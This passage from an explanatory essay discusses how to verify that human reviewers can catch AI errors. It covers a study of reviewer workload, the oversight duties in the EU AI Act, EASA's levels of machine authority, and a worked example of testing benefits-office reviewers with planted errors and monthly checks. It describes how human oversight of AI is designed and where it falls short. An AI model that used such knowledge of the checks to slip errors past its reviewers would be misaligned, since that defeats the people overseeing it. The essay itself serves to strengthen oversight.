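Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems that answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Choosing GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would have meant almost 100 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

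The researchers state that they assumed h was 90% and did not measure the reviewers. They point out that under this assumption, no arrangement they tested could exceed 90% reliability, however good the threshold. READY can also calculate the lowest h at which an arrangement would pass. In the invented example, that minimum is 85% for a target of 85%, ignoring sampling error. Managers can then check whether their reviewers are at least that good.

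Suppose a programme tests its reviewers on 100 cases and 90 cases end up right. The lower 95% confidence limit on h is about 84%, so the arrangement narrowly fails. It would have passed if the programme had assumed that h was 90%.

Programmes have to measure reviewers' success rate on the kind of answers that reviewers will receive. These are the answers in which the agent has the least confidence, and they are probably harder than average, so a success rate from routine work may be too high. READY's basic formula also gives trivial and fatal mistakes the same weight, so an organisation doing high-stakes work should add a separate limit on severe errors.

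### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the Act's text, reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much. In the spacecraft experiment, most of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still missed its first failure.

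Organisations that use high-risk AI must choose overseers who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. But the EU AI Act doesn't say how to establish competence, and it sets no test or minimum catch rate. It requires two people to confirm a match separately for some biometric identification, but doesn't specify how skilled they must be.

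In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the EU's rules on high-risk AI and weakened a general duty to train staff.

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Already in force, in its weaker form since July 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
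| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Under the new wording on literacy, organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union explains that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small ones most. That is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot, but the high-risk rules do not require a test either. By contrast, European rules require airport screeners who read X-ray images to pass an image test to be certified, and to be recertified at least every three years.

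An organisation can therefore meet the training duty without showing that anyone can catch an error. It is less clear whether it could defend its choice of overseers as "competent" after a serious accident. A record of the share of errors they caught in tests would be much better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

### EASA's levels of authority

Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation, so EASA is writing its own rules to reflect the Act's requirements. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes four levels of human and machine roles. The last column below lists what each level implies is left for people to do.

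| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Make decisions without dealing with the AI directly |
| 1 | Helps people understand a situation or decide | Judge the advice and decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Watch and override |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Step in from a distance, or not at all |

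The FAA's levels A to E are based on how much harm a failure could do, and EASA's levels are based on how much authority the machine has. A programme can raise either the potential harm or the machine's authority first. EASA plans to start low on both. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be.

Moving up EASA's levels changes the overseer's job. Judging advice at level 1 gives her practice at making decisions, but at level 2 she has to watch a machine make them and interrupt it when necessary. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, describes two forms of oversight at level 3. In one, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and in the other, a separate automated system does the monitoring. Waiting for alerts resembles the work of a driverless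 car's remote staff, so practice at continuous watching may not help much.

None of this is binding yet. EASA's first proposed rules cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to public comments, which closed in March, and that a second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. Level 3 appears only in draft guidance, on which EASA (2026) took comments until August 12.

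EASA recognises the problem of readiness, writing that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests regulators ask whether the human role is realistic when things go wrong. Its paper lists training, alerts, override and recovery as parts of that role, but sets no minimum standard for the people who fill it.

### A worked example of a gate

An organisation could combine these methods into a gate, a test that people must pass before an AI system moves to higher stakes. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office has used AI to draft letters for a year and now wants it to decide disability claims. Ten reviewers would check every decision before it takes effect.

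The office first needs examples of AI errors in deciding claims, because errors in letters would test the wrong skill. For a few months the AI decides real claims "in shadow", meaning caseworkers decide them as before and the AI's decisions have no effect. Experts examine the claims where the AI and the caseworkers disagree, plus a sample where they agree, since both could be wrong. They pick 120 AI errors that would have seriously harmed a claimant, such as ignoring a medical report.

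They mix 120 wrong decisions with 2,280 correct ones, so that 5% are wrong. Each reviewer gets 240 decisions, 12 of them wrong. Reviewing them takes 20 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers know that the set contains errors but not how many.

The office wants to be 95% confident that the team catches at least 90% of serious errors. It could test the team on fewer than 120 errors, but then a good team would often fail by bad luck.

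| Planted errors | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing if the team really catches 95% | Chance of passing if it really catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 120 | 6 | 61% | 99% |

In every row, a team that really catches only 90% of errors has at most a 5% chance of passing. On a test with 120 errors, the chance is about 4% per attempt but about 11% over three attempts. The office should therefore limit retests, use new errors each time and require more training between attempts.

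Three further rules cover what the overall score would hide:

- Reviewers may wrongly stop no more than 20% of the correct decisions. Otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything. The office sets this figure by how many decisions it can afford to recheck.
- Anyone who misses three or more of her 12 errors gets more training before she reviews real claims. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 2% chance of missing that many, while one who catches half has a 98% chance.
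- The team must halt the system in an unannounced drill and carry on deciding claims by hand, because unpredictable drills test whether people can recognise an emergency as well as respond to it.

The office should also ask whether catching 90% of serious errors is good enough. If the AI makes a serious error in 2% of claims, reviewers who catch 90% of those errors will miss one in every 500 claims. At 20,000 claims a year, that affects 40 people. If that is too many, the office needs a better AI system, a second check or a higher catch rate. Demonstrating a higher catch rate takes more planted errors.

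After the team passes, the office keeps planting 40 errors a month among real claims and removes any missed ones before they affect anyone. If reviewers miss seven or more in a month, the office moves the system back a stage. Caseworkers then go back to deciding every claim themselves, with the AI running in shadow, until the team passes a new test. A team that still catches 95% of planted errors has a 0.3% chance of moving back in any month, or about 4% in a year. If the catch rate falls to 80%, the office has a 71% chance of noticing in the first month and 92% within two. The office also moves the system back after a single real error from its list of unacceptable failures.

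The people who want the system to expand should not be able to waive these rules. An independent board like the one that stopped the Dutch trial could choose the errors, see the results first and decide when the system moves to higher stakes.

### Objections to the gate

The most obvious objection is that the test takes 200 hours of reviewers' time, about an eighth of what ten people work in a month, and experts need many more hours to find the errors and check the correct decisions. But waiting for 120 errors to occur naturally would take far more time, since the AI would have to make about 60,000 decisions if 0.2% of them contained a serious error. A small organisation could share a collection of errors with others that do the same work. If it lacks the resources for any such test, that is a reason to keep AI out of the decisions where errors could do the most harm.

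A more serious worry is that reviewers will learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. An odd date or a change in style may give away an edited document, and reviewers may recognise errors they have seen before. The office can reduce this risk by planting mistakes the AI has actually made and using each one only once. It can also have experts recheck a random sample of ordinary approved decisions. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but the rechecks suggest that they catch only 70% of real ones, the test overstates their ability.

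Planting errors can also make real ones easier to catch, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common (the prevalence effect). The office's test has an error rate of 5%, which may be several times the real rate, so it probably overstates how well people catch errors in real work. Lowering the rate to 1% would require reviewing 12,000 decisions, which would take 1,000 hours. It would take less time to treat the test as a minimum requirement and rely on the monthly checks, where planted errors can be rare.

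No test can include a failure that nobody has thought of. The office can get some idea of how reviewers handle unfamiliar errors by leaving one kind out of their training and including it only in the test. If they catch 97% of the familiar kinds but 40% of the new one, they have learned to spot particular errors but not how to check a claim. When people were trained with automation failures, they likewise became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met. Outsiders can also invent faults without telling the office what to expect, as undercover investigators do at airports. The next unknown failure may still be nothing like the invented ones, so the office also needs limits on how many claims the system decides before anyone audits them, and a way to reverse decisions. If nobody could reverse or survive a failure, passing this kind of test would be poor evidence of safety.

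The last objection is that AI systems change faster than people can be tested on them. READY requires a new evaluation after any material change to the agent. Halldale reports that EASA's proposal for aviation would bar certified systems from learning in operation and allow updates only through a controlled process. Many offices have no such control, because their supplier may replace the model every few months.

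Not everything needs retesting when the software changes, however. Reviewers will still know the benefit rules, so the office could test that knowledge once a year. For each new version, it could run the AI in shadow, see which errors are new, and test reviewers on those. The old version would decide all claims until they pass. If the supplier won't keep the old version available long enough for this, the office shouldn't let that supplier's system decide disability claims.
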